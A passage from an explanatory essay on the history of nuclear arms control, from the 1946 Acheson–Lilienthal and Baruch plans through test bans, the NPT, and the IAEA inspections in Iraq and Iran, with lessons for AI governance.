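The United States now needed something to propose. Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. The others were Oppenheimer and three executives, one each from a telephone, a chemical and an electrical company. Oppenheimer taught his colleagues the physics and did most of the drafting. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) recall in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* that they at first expected only to list alternatives. After seven weeks they agreed on a single plan, and their report soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

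The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious scheme, which was to ban atomic weapons, let every country run its own mines and reactors, and send inspectors to check on them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that the steps that lead to a power station and to a bomb are the same for much of the way, so an inspector would often have to judge what the operator intended. It cited an estimate that a single plant using gaseous diffusion, one of the methods Oak Ridge had used to enrich uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to watch people as well as meters and accounts.

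The consultants also doubted that the inspectors would be good enough. Inspectors could not look for signs of a technique they had never heard of, and the best scientists would not want a career in policing. Even an honest government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start a secret programme of its own, which is the security dilemma again.

They proposed taking the dangerous work out of national hands. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough fissile material, and turning that material into a weapon. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would have a monopoly on this work. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium (another metal that can be turned into nuclear fuel), and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and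 plutonium reactors. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a new material or method became dangerous.

Everything else would stay with countries and companies, mostly under licence. Hospitals could use radioactive tracers, universities could run small reactors, and utilities could eventually build power stations that ran on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants expected the division between safe and dangerous activities to change as the science advanced, and wanted the Authority to keep revising it.

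This division makes cheating much easier to spot. If countries may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector has to show that some of it is being diverted to weapons. Under the plan, only the Authority may mine uranium, so any other mine is a violation from the day it opens, whatever the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a violation a "red light". It concedes that a country might hide one illegal operation, but says that no country could hide every step from mine to bomb. Of the five tests of an agreement on a decisive technology, the plan does best on the last, because it names a visible event that calls for a response.

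A government might still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil, and the consultants did not imagine that UN guards could stop a great power from doing so. They wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance", so that if one country seized its share, the others would have similar facilities within reach. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, as far as possible, in forms unsuitable for bombs. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war. The plan therefore offered other governments time to respond, but left the response to them.

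The plan's weakest technical point was denaturing. The consultants hoped to make uranium-235 and plutonium unusable in bombs by mixing each with another isotope, a variant of the same element that cannot be separated out chemically. Countries could then safely use the mixture in their own power stations. This partly works for uranium, because adding enough uranium-238 makes it useless for a bomb until someone enriches it again. But almost any mixture of plutonium isotopes can be used in a weapon. The consultants admitted that a country could undo denaturing with a large effort and that new discoveries might change their conclusions. Groves and other critics attacked the idea as soon as the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe think the planners could plausibly have seen the problem at the time.

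The consultants left open the political questions of penalties and when the United States would stop making bombs. They proposed no penalties because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, stressed in its covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop production at the outset.

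The Authority would first survey and control raw materials, which meant sending geologists into the Soviet Union. The American plants would stay where they were during the transition. If the plan collapsed partway through, Barnard and colleagues assured their readers, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". So the imbalance Moscow objected to that summer was already in the plan before Bernard Baruch changed it.

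### Baruch and Gromyko

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had served presidents since the First World War. Truman chose him to represent the United States on the Commission largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. He refused to be a "messenger boy" and insisted on a say in policy. On 14 June 1946 he opened his speech to the Commission with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment).

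Baruch kept the Atomic Development Authority but added certain and immediate penalties for any country that broke the rules. No government would be able to escape them by using its veto in the UN Security Council. The veto allowed any of the Council's five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, to block a decision. Baruch wanted a simple majority to decide in atomic cases, as *The Manhattan Project* explains.

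OSTI treats enforcement as Baruch's one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe find others that made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to business. Private companies would do much of the mining and refining, under inspection. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable, and end with the United States giving up its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could learn what they wanted to know about Soviet uranium and then withdraw with little loss.

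The fight over the formal veto was probably a waste of effort. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, all criticised Baruch's stand on it. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories would be free to respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the UN's voting rules. But Baruch had told the public that his position was essential and could hardly drop it. The veto was the Soviets' main protection in the UN, where the United States and its allies had most of the votes.

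On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a plan that reversed the order. All countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy any they had within three months of the treaty taking effect. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would see that countries kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, with the veto intact. Violations would be crimes against humanity, but each country would set the penalties in its own laws.

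Gromyko's plan set a clear written limit but included hardly any verification. Only the United States had bombs to destroy, and in return it would have received a promise it had no good way to check. A government that secretly built a bomb would also have been responsible for punishing itself. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow never expected the Americans to accept the plan and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

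The Soviet position shifted a little that autumn. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, wrote to Moscow in October that the Soviet stance was weak because it appeared to oppose verification as such. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the cables that followed between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved two days later. But these bodies were to sit within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and Molotov had just publicly denounced the Baruch Plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly.

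### Bikini, a new law and the vote

Neither country paused its bomb programme during the talks. On 1 July, less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll, and it set off another under water on 25 July. Truman had approved the tests in January, and they were held partly because the rival armed services were arguing over what the bomb meant for the navy. But their timing made it easier for Moscow to question whether the Americans were serious about giving up the weapon.

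On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Congress had been arguing since the previous October about whether soldiers or civilians should run the domestic atomic energy program. In February the press revealed a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which helped the supporters of military control and turned many Americans against sharing anything with Moscow. The act gave control to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (an American agency, separate from the UN body), but it imposed strict secrecy. It forbade sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries, even Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place.

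This was the opposite of what the Acheson–Lilienthal plan needed. Barnard and colleagues had warned that the UN body could not begin work unless the United States gave it some secret information, and that the Authority would need far more once it started operating. A treaty could have overridden the act, but the negotiators had to reach one first. The domestic fight also used up the energy of the atomic scientists, the plan's keenest supporters. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, found that the scientists put much more thought into civilian control at home than into the American plans for international control.

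At the end of December 1946 the UN commission voted on a report that contained Baruch's proposals. Ten members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a refusal, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch resigned a few days later.

The talks continued for another two and a half years. In March 1947 the Security Council asked for a second report. By the middle of that year Oppenheimer had lost hope, and he asked Baruch's successor, Frederick Osborn, to have the United States withdraw from the talks. In late 1948 the two sides still disagreed about the order of steps. A draft Soviet directive from that November, in the Wilson Center's collection, dismisses a proposed system of production quotas as useless without a ban on the weapons. The UN commission suspended its work in July 1949, a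 month before the first Soviet test.

### Weighing the explanations

The dispute over the order of steps was about more than bargaining, since every possible order left one side exposed. In July 1946 Wallace wrote to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. He said the United States was asking to see both cards before deciding whether to go on with the game. A survey would also have shown American bombers where to strike. The order Gromyko proposed would have exposed the United States instead, because the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could tell whether the Soviets were building some.

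A better timetable might have narrowed this gap, but it would not have solved the underlying problem that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side reveal enough to endanger the other. Political scientists call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given Washington enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

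Even so, Stalin's wishes were probably decisive. He had launched a crash bomb programme within weeks of Hiroshima, disliked having foreign missions in the country, and did not seem to fear an arms race. Forty years later Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have insisted on building a bomb. This recollection is late and was published in a book by Gromyko's son, but Gromyko had conducted the negotiations, and his account fits what Stalin did at the time. The cables of late 1946 show that Stalin and Molotov took great care over the wording of resolutions. The Wilson Center commentary explains this as an effort to look reasonable and to deny the Americans any political gain from their nuclear monopoly, and cautions against taking it as a sign that they wanted an agreement.

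Secrecy made American officials less willing to trade. Groves was telling them that the monopoly would last for many years, and Truman believed him, which left the government with little reason to give it up quickly. Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of world output. Because the effort was secret, he did not explain it, and scientists who expected a Soviet bomb much sooner could not properly challenge his estimate.

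Secrecy also hid how small the arsenal was. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true number in 1947. American officials were deciding what to ask in return for the bombs without knowing how many there were. They were really bargaining over the plants and the expertise, which were worth far more than the few finished weapons.

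Domestic politics helps explain Baruch's appointment and his focus on the veto. It explains less about why the attempt failed, because the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan would also have required Stalin to admit foreign surveyors and give up his programme.

By the second half of 1946, neither the American nor the Soviet government was negotiating in good faith. By Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it once had and, like the Soviets, continued the talks for propaganda. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a weaker one, because without a deal the United States would keep its lead. The consultants who wrote the original plan had believed in it, though, and Truman seems to have been interested until Soviet pressure on Turkey and other disputes persuaded him that concessions were pointless. The bad faith resulted largely from the earlier disagreements,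 but it also removed any chance of settling them.

Some AI policy scholars attribute the failure to unfairness. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that rivals will reject AI proposals that attempt the same. The Soviets did see the plan that way, with reason, but that doesn't show they would have accepted a fairer one, and nothing in the cables suggests they would have.

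### Would an earlier or more generous offer have worked?

The case for an earlier offer is strongest for 1944, when the wartime alliance still held, the Soviet programme was small, and nobody had used the bomb. Bohr's proposal was worth trying because there was little to lose by officially telling Stalin what his spies had already told him. Instead, at Potsdam in July 1945, Truman mentioned to him only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force. An open approach might have made Stalin less suspicious, but it is not clear that it would have made him want a bomb any less. There is no good evidence that the proposal would have succeeded. The Soviet documents that the Wilson Center discusses date from October 1946 onwards, so they cannot show how he would have answered in 1944.

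A more generous offer in 1946 might have included a halt to American bomb production at the start, or a Soviet veto over penalties. It would have been risky for the United States. Acheson's committee thought that the information needed for the first talks could bring a well-equipped rival's bomb forward by as much as a year. Congress would probably have resisted, since it had been unhappy with Byrnes's much milder diplomacy. A halt would have answered the complaint in *Pravda* that the Americans could go on making bombs throughout most of the process, but not Stalin's objection to inspectors.

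Zaidi and Dafoe therefore look for success only in what they call distant counterfactuals. In one, Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945 and his successors are more accommodating. In another, the United States and the Soviet Union have equal conventional and nuclear forces, which makes a symmetrical bargain easier to find. In a third, their leaders care much more about the coming arms race. In reality, most American officials were looking no more than about ten years ahead.

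The American atomic monopoly was never strong enough to impose international control on the Soviet Union by force. Several generals nonetheless favoured a preventive war, and in 1949 the military writer George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. According to one listener, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, at times a pacifist, argued in a speech for attacking before the Soviets had the bomb. But the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it did not know where to aim them. The Red Army could have overrun much of Europe in reply, and the American public did not want another war.

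### Lessons from a single case

Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is hopeful. A proposal that would normally sound naive can become official policy if a technology is shocking enough and people have lost confidence in ordinary politics. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, formally offered to hand it over to an international body on certain conditions. No other weapon of the 1940s prompted such a plan.

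Officials who thought mainly in terms of national power backed international control while it was popular and required no sacrifice, but quickly dropped it when the talks became difficult. Zaidi and Dafoe still think the support of such officials may be crucial, because they hold the senior posts. The two also suggest approaching officials about to leave office, as Stimson was, because they have a legacy to think of and little to lose.

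Technical experts greatly influenced the plan but had very little say in what happened to it. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report could not have existed without Oppenheimer, but he had made a poor impression on Truman, who called him a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from later policy. The scientists were also unprepared to respond when Truman chose Baruch. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should spend time learning how politics works and finding allies, even if that means doing less research.

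Another of their lessons is that international control is easier when dangerous activities can be separated from useful ones cleanly and in a way that others can check. The consultants could do this for uranium mines and enrichment plants, which are large physical operations. For power stations they had to rely on denaturing, which was the weakest part of the plan.

Zaidi and Dafoe caution that the final failure is weak evidence about other technologies. They describe the period as, to some extent, a single observation, because one large shock to the decisions could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying the smaller events within it, such as how officials came to believe that the American nuclear monopoly would last a long time. Their account relies mostly on American sources, since historians have written much less about the Soviet side.

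This warning is slightly at odds with their view that failure was overdetermined. They treat Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 as a distant counterfactual, but he was 66 and in poor health, so it was hardly a remote possibility. It is safer to say that agreement in 1946 was very unlikely with Stalin in power, however well the Americans had drafted their plan. That claim concerns one ruler and one weapon, so it does not show whether other governments could agree to control a different technology.

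## How far did treaties stop nuclear testing and the spread of the bomb?

A 1963 treaty ended most nuclear explosions in the open air, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground for another three decades. Governments had more success in limiting the spread of the bomb. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. It is hard to say how much treaties contributed, since alliances, American pressure and the cost of a weapons programme discouraged many of the same countries.

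### Atoms for Peace

After the Baruch Plan failed, governments settled for much less than international control. By 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations that December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give fissile material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity.

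The result was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. According to the IAEA's *History*, 81 countries had unanimously approved its statute the year before. The agency was to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its help for military ends. It inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, unlike the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946.

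Inspections started slowly, partly because India and other developing countries opposed safeguards with Soviet support. According to a history page from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, the first safeguards covered a Japanese research reactor in 1959, and the first inspection took place at a small reactor in Norway in 1962.

Atoms for Peace also helped spread the means of making a bomb. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium produced in a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with American heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had warned that intentions would be difficult to judge in this way.

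### The Cuban crisis and the hotline

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for nearly two weeks the two countries were close to war. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

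During the crisis a message could take up to 12 hours to travel between Moscow and Washington, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone*. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line made up of two teleprinter links, one by cable and one by radio. Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that they preferred text to telephone calls because calls would have forced leaders to rely on hurried translation. The governments used the line almost two dozen times during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, including to explain the movements of American warships that Moscow might have thought hostile.

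The two sides agreed on the hotline within months of the crisis, probably because it did not limit weapons or require inspectors. It reduced the danger that they would start a war by mistake, but it did not slow the arms race.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

By then the talks on a test ban had dragged on for eight years. Public pressure came mainly from concern about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion in the open air scatters over great distances. JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that fallout was found in wheat and milk in the northern United States in 1959.

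The obstacle was underground testing. When a bomb explodes in the air, other countries can collect the debris outside the tester's borders. An explosion deep underground may release no debris, and from far away its tremor can look like a small earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites. The Soviets feared that inspectors would spy, and especially that they would discover how much Moscow had exaggerated the number of weapons it could deliver. The 1946 talks had run into the same problem.

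*Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) gives the best account of the bargaining over a test ban. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations, backed by inspections where necessary, could verify a complete ban on testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn while they negotiated. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. That month Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which they could monitor without inspections. Moscow refused, saying it would accept only a complete ban.

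After the Cuban crisis Khrushchev offered to allow two or three inspections, but the Americans wanted more. By July 1963 he had withdrawn the offer and accepted a partial ban instead. He told the American delegation in Moscow that their assurances about spying were like a cat promising to eat the mice in a room but not the bacon. Once both sides had given up on banning underground tests, they finished the text in less than two weeks.

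The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August 1963, 18 years after the Trinity test. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris falls outside the country that carries out the test. The negotiators had limited the ban to tests that each side could detect from its own territory.

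This made a treaty possible but greatly reduced its effect on the arms race. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 600 nuclear tests up to the end of 1963 and 1,456 afterwards. The yearly average rose from about 32 before the treaty to about 44 between 1964 and 1996. Kennedy had won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories.

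The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China stayed outside it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. But Kimball and Boese point out that once people stopped fearing fallout, they put less pressure on their governments to ban all tests. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb somewhat because underground tests cost much more. The treaty did not stop China, which exploded its first bomb 14 months after the signing.

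Neither superpower was keen to enforce the rule on debris. Some underground tests leaked, including an American one in December 1970 that sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet high. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between Washington and Moscow to avoid publicly accusing each other of possible breaches.

### The ban that is not in force

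The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Only ten nuclear tests have taken place since it opened for signature, all by India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed it. The treaty is not the only reason there have been so few, because the Soviet Union had last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the negotiations began. France and China are better evidence of its influence, since both carried out their final tests in 1996, as the talks were ending.

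The treaty has still not come into force, because its negotiators required ratification by all 44 countries on a list of those with nuclear reactors. They wanted to bind every state that might be able to build a bomb, but the rule gave each of the 44 a veto. Nine ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 in 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support is otherwise nearly universal, with 188 signatures by September 2026, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

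The treaty's monitoring network is already running. CTBTO (2026), a statement by the organisation in Vienna that operates the network, reports that 307 of 337 planned facilities are working. Some monitor tremors in the ground, and others monitor sound waves in the ocean or very low-pitched sound in the air. The rest test for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network can reliably detect explosions as small as the equivalent of about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

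Below that level the evidence can be ambiguous. In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its former test site. China called the charge groundless. The network had recorded two very small tremors there, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for the organisation to determine their cause. A Norwegian seismological foundation examined the signal and could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

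American officials say that China muffled its tests by decoupling, or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, an American scientific review in 2012 estimated that decoupling could make an explosion in rock look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton blast would then look like one of about 8 to 15 tons. The method is difficult to use because the tester cannot be sure beforehand how much the cavity will muffle the blast. The United States is also running experiments to get better at detecting decoupled tests, and Trevithick (2026) describes one in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*.

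The 2012 review found that explosions of less than 100 tons could help a country test the safety of its weapons or develop simple low-yield ones. Explosions of up to 1,000 tons could help it improve its designs. The network is therefore good at catching a country that tests its first bomb, if the bomb is of ordinary size, but an experienced nuclear power might learn something useful without being caught. The treaty lets inspectors visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once the treaty is in force.

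The voluntary halt to testing has also become less secure. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He gave the task to the Department of War, though the Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses whether he meant explosions or only test flights of missiles. Russia also threatened to resume testing. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in September 2026 that the administration had taken no active steps towards an explosive test that year, but he believed it was still exploring its options.

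The dispute over Lop Nur might be easier to settle than the politics make it seem. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the agency that maintains American warheads, proposed that the United States, Russia and China use radiation detectors to monitor one another's permitted experiments. In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France endorsed talks on detecting tests of any size. Such measures would not require the nine missing ratifications.

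### The bargain of 1968

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It has 191 parties and divides them into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other parties promised never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a promise of negotiations on disarmament. France and China did not join until 1992.

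Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues believe the NPT became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from everyone else. The treaty's terms fit this view, since the NPT, unlike the Baruch Plan of 1946, required neither superpower to give up anything at once.

Safeguards begin when a country without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and submits the designs of the plants that handle it. The plants' operators keep accounts and report what enters and leaves. Inspectors visit to count fuel assemblies, weigh containers and take samples, and they leave cameras and seals to cover the time between visits.

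From time to time the agency works out how much material a plant should have. If a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 400 and ships out 380, it should have 1,020 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 1,017, the missing three may have been diverted, but they may also be stuck in the pipes or result from imprecise scales. The agency has to decide whether the gap is too large for such explanations. It pays particular attention to gaps approaching 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, because that might be enough for a bomb. At the largest plants, measurement errors alone can exceed these amounts over a year, so the cameras and seals matter as much as the measurements.

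If the agency cannot get satisfactory answers, its 35-country board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The NPT has no penalties of its own, and the five countries it allows to keep nuclear weapons are also the five with a veto in the Council. Baruch had wanted to rule out the veto in atomic cases.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections of the plants it declared. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers to search the country, and they found a large secret weapons programme. According to IAEA (1992), it was the first time "in the history of the safeguards system" that an NPT party had broken its agreement in this way.

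Some of the work had gone on at a nuclear centre that inspectors already visited, where the areas Iraq had declared took up not much more than a quarter of the site, according to an IAEA account. One of Iraq's methods of enriching uranium was an electromagnetic process that Oak Ridge had used during the Second World War and the United States had abandoned soon afterwards. Western experts had dismissed it as outdated, although the details had been public for decades. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* cites an estimate by David Kay, one of the chief inspectors, that 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers had taken part in the nuclear effort. Iraq expected to be producing large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to another inspector's assessment on exportcontrols.info.

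The bookkeeping was designed to show whether declared material had gone missing, so it could not reveal plants that Iraq had never declared. In 1997 the IAEA therefore introduced the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which a country reports more of its nuclear activities and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors may also take dust samples, since tiny traces can reveal secret enrichment. But the protocol is voluntary, and some of the countries of greatest concern do not apply it.

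Inspectors with enough power could do much more than keep accounts. Hymans (2014), reviewing a history of the inspections in Iraq, writes that inspections and sanctions had reduced the country's nuclear programme "to nothing" during the 1990s. The American and British governments recognised this only after the 2003 invasion, which they had launched partly because they believed Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. But the Security Council had imposed these inspections on a defeated country, and few governments would voluntarily give inspectors the same powers.

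### Who has the bomb, and why others do not

Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons. The first three never joined the NPT. Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb, but it probably had one before the treaty opened for signature. Pakistan first tested a bomb in May 1998, about two weeks after a series of Indian tests, a clear case of the security dilemma.

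North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that its account of how much plutonium it had made did not match their samples. The checks worked, but other governments could not agree on how to make North Korea comply. The NPT allows any party to leave on three months' notice if it considers that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

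Many more countries considered building the bomb but did not. Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan, Argentina, Brazil and Libya all gave up nuclear programmes with a real or suspected military purpose. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons left on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up.

The NPT does not deserve credit for the whole gap between Kennedy's 15 to 25 nuclear powers and the actual nine. Kennedy was warning of what might happen without further agreements, and many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one enough. Countries that did want one had reason to stay out of the treaty, as India, Pakistan and Israel did, so the good record of its members is partly a result of who chose to join.

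In most of the cases below, the government's reasons for giving up the bomb had little to do with the NPT itself. West Germany and Japan had American protection, which made a bomb of their own less urgent. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for their defence. South Africa's leaders decided to disarm as the wars on its borders ended and they prepared to give up white minority rule. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions. Argentina and Brazil began inspecting each other's plants in 1991, before either had joined the NPT.

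The treaty probably mattered most to countries that would have built a bomb only if their neighbours did. Safeguards gave them a way to find out whether their neighbours were building one, and a broken promise gave other governments better grounds for sanctions. Peaceful nuclear trade also helped. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that the United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves. The sharp line they see between peaceful and military nuclear work exists for countries that import their fuel. It is much less sharp for countries that make their own, because the same machines can enrich uranium for a power station or, if they run for longer, for a bomb.

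### The promise to disarm

The parties promised in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. The article sets no deadline or numerical target, and nobody inspects the nuclear powers for compliance. The United States and Russia did eventually make large cuts, but more than half a century later all five nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026) argues in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that none of them can credibly claim to be complying. He runs an organisation that campaigns for disarmament, but his case is strong, because the article requires negotiations and in June 2026 no nuclear-armed states were negotiating limits on their arsenals.

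The parties review the treaty about every five years. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, like those of 2015 and 2022. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that three conferences in a row had never failed before.

The immediate dispute was over Iran. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The president of the conference saw no way to satisfy both countries and did not put the text to the members.

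The draft had already lost most of its substance on disarmament. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of the deletions, including a halt to producing fissile material for weapons and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Supporters of the comprehensive test ban kept a call for its ratification in the draft, over American opposition.

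The failure did not change anyone's legal obligations, and no country left the treaty over it. But the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned the nuclear powers that if they did not keep their promises, they could not assume other countries would go on keeping theirs. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### Inspections after the attacks on Iran

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970 and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined the campaign.

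The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating, and ended inspections there. When the bombing started, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. By the agency's standard, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026, the agency reported that it could not establish how much of the material remained or where it was (summarised in EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026).

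A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear sites. By November inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025, and in the previous quarter they had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

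The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says that Iran is legally obliged to let inspectors in and that no technical reason prevents them from returning. Iran replies that routine inspections are "materially impracticable" while it is under attack, in the words of *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran's ambassador to the agency says that blaming Iran for the interruption confuses the victim with the aggressor.

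Iran's legal duty is clear, but its worry about security is at least partly real. Bombers struck plants that it had opened to inspectors, a danger the Soviet Union also faced in 1946. The attacks probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left other governments knowing less about its most dangerous material than they had before.

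## How far did treaties between Washington and Moscow stop the arms race?

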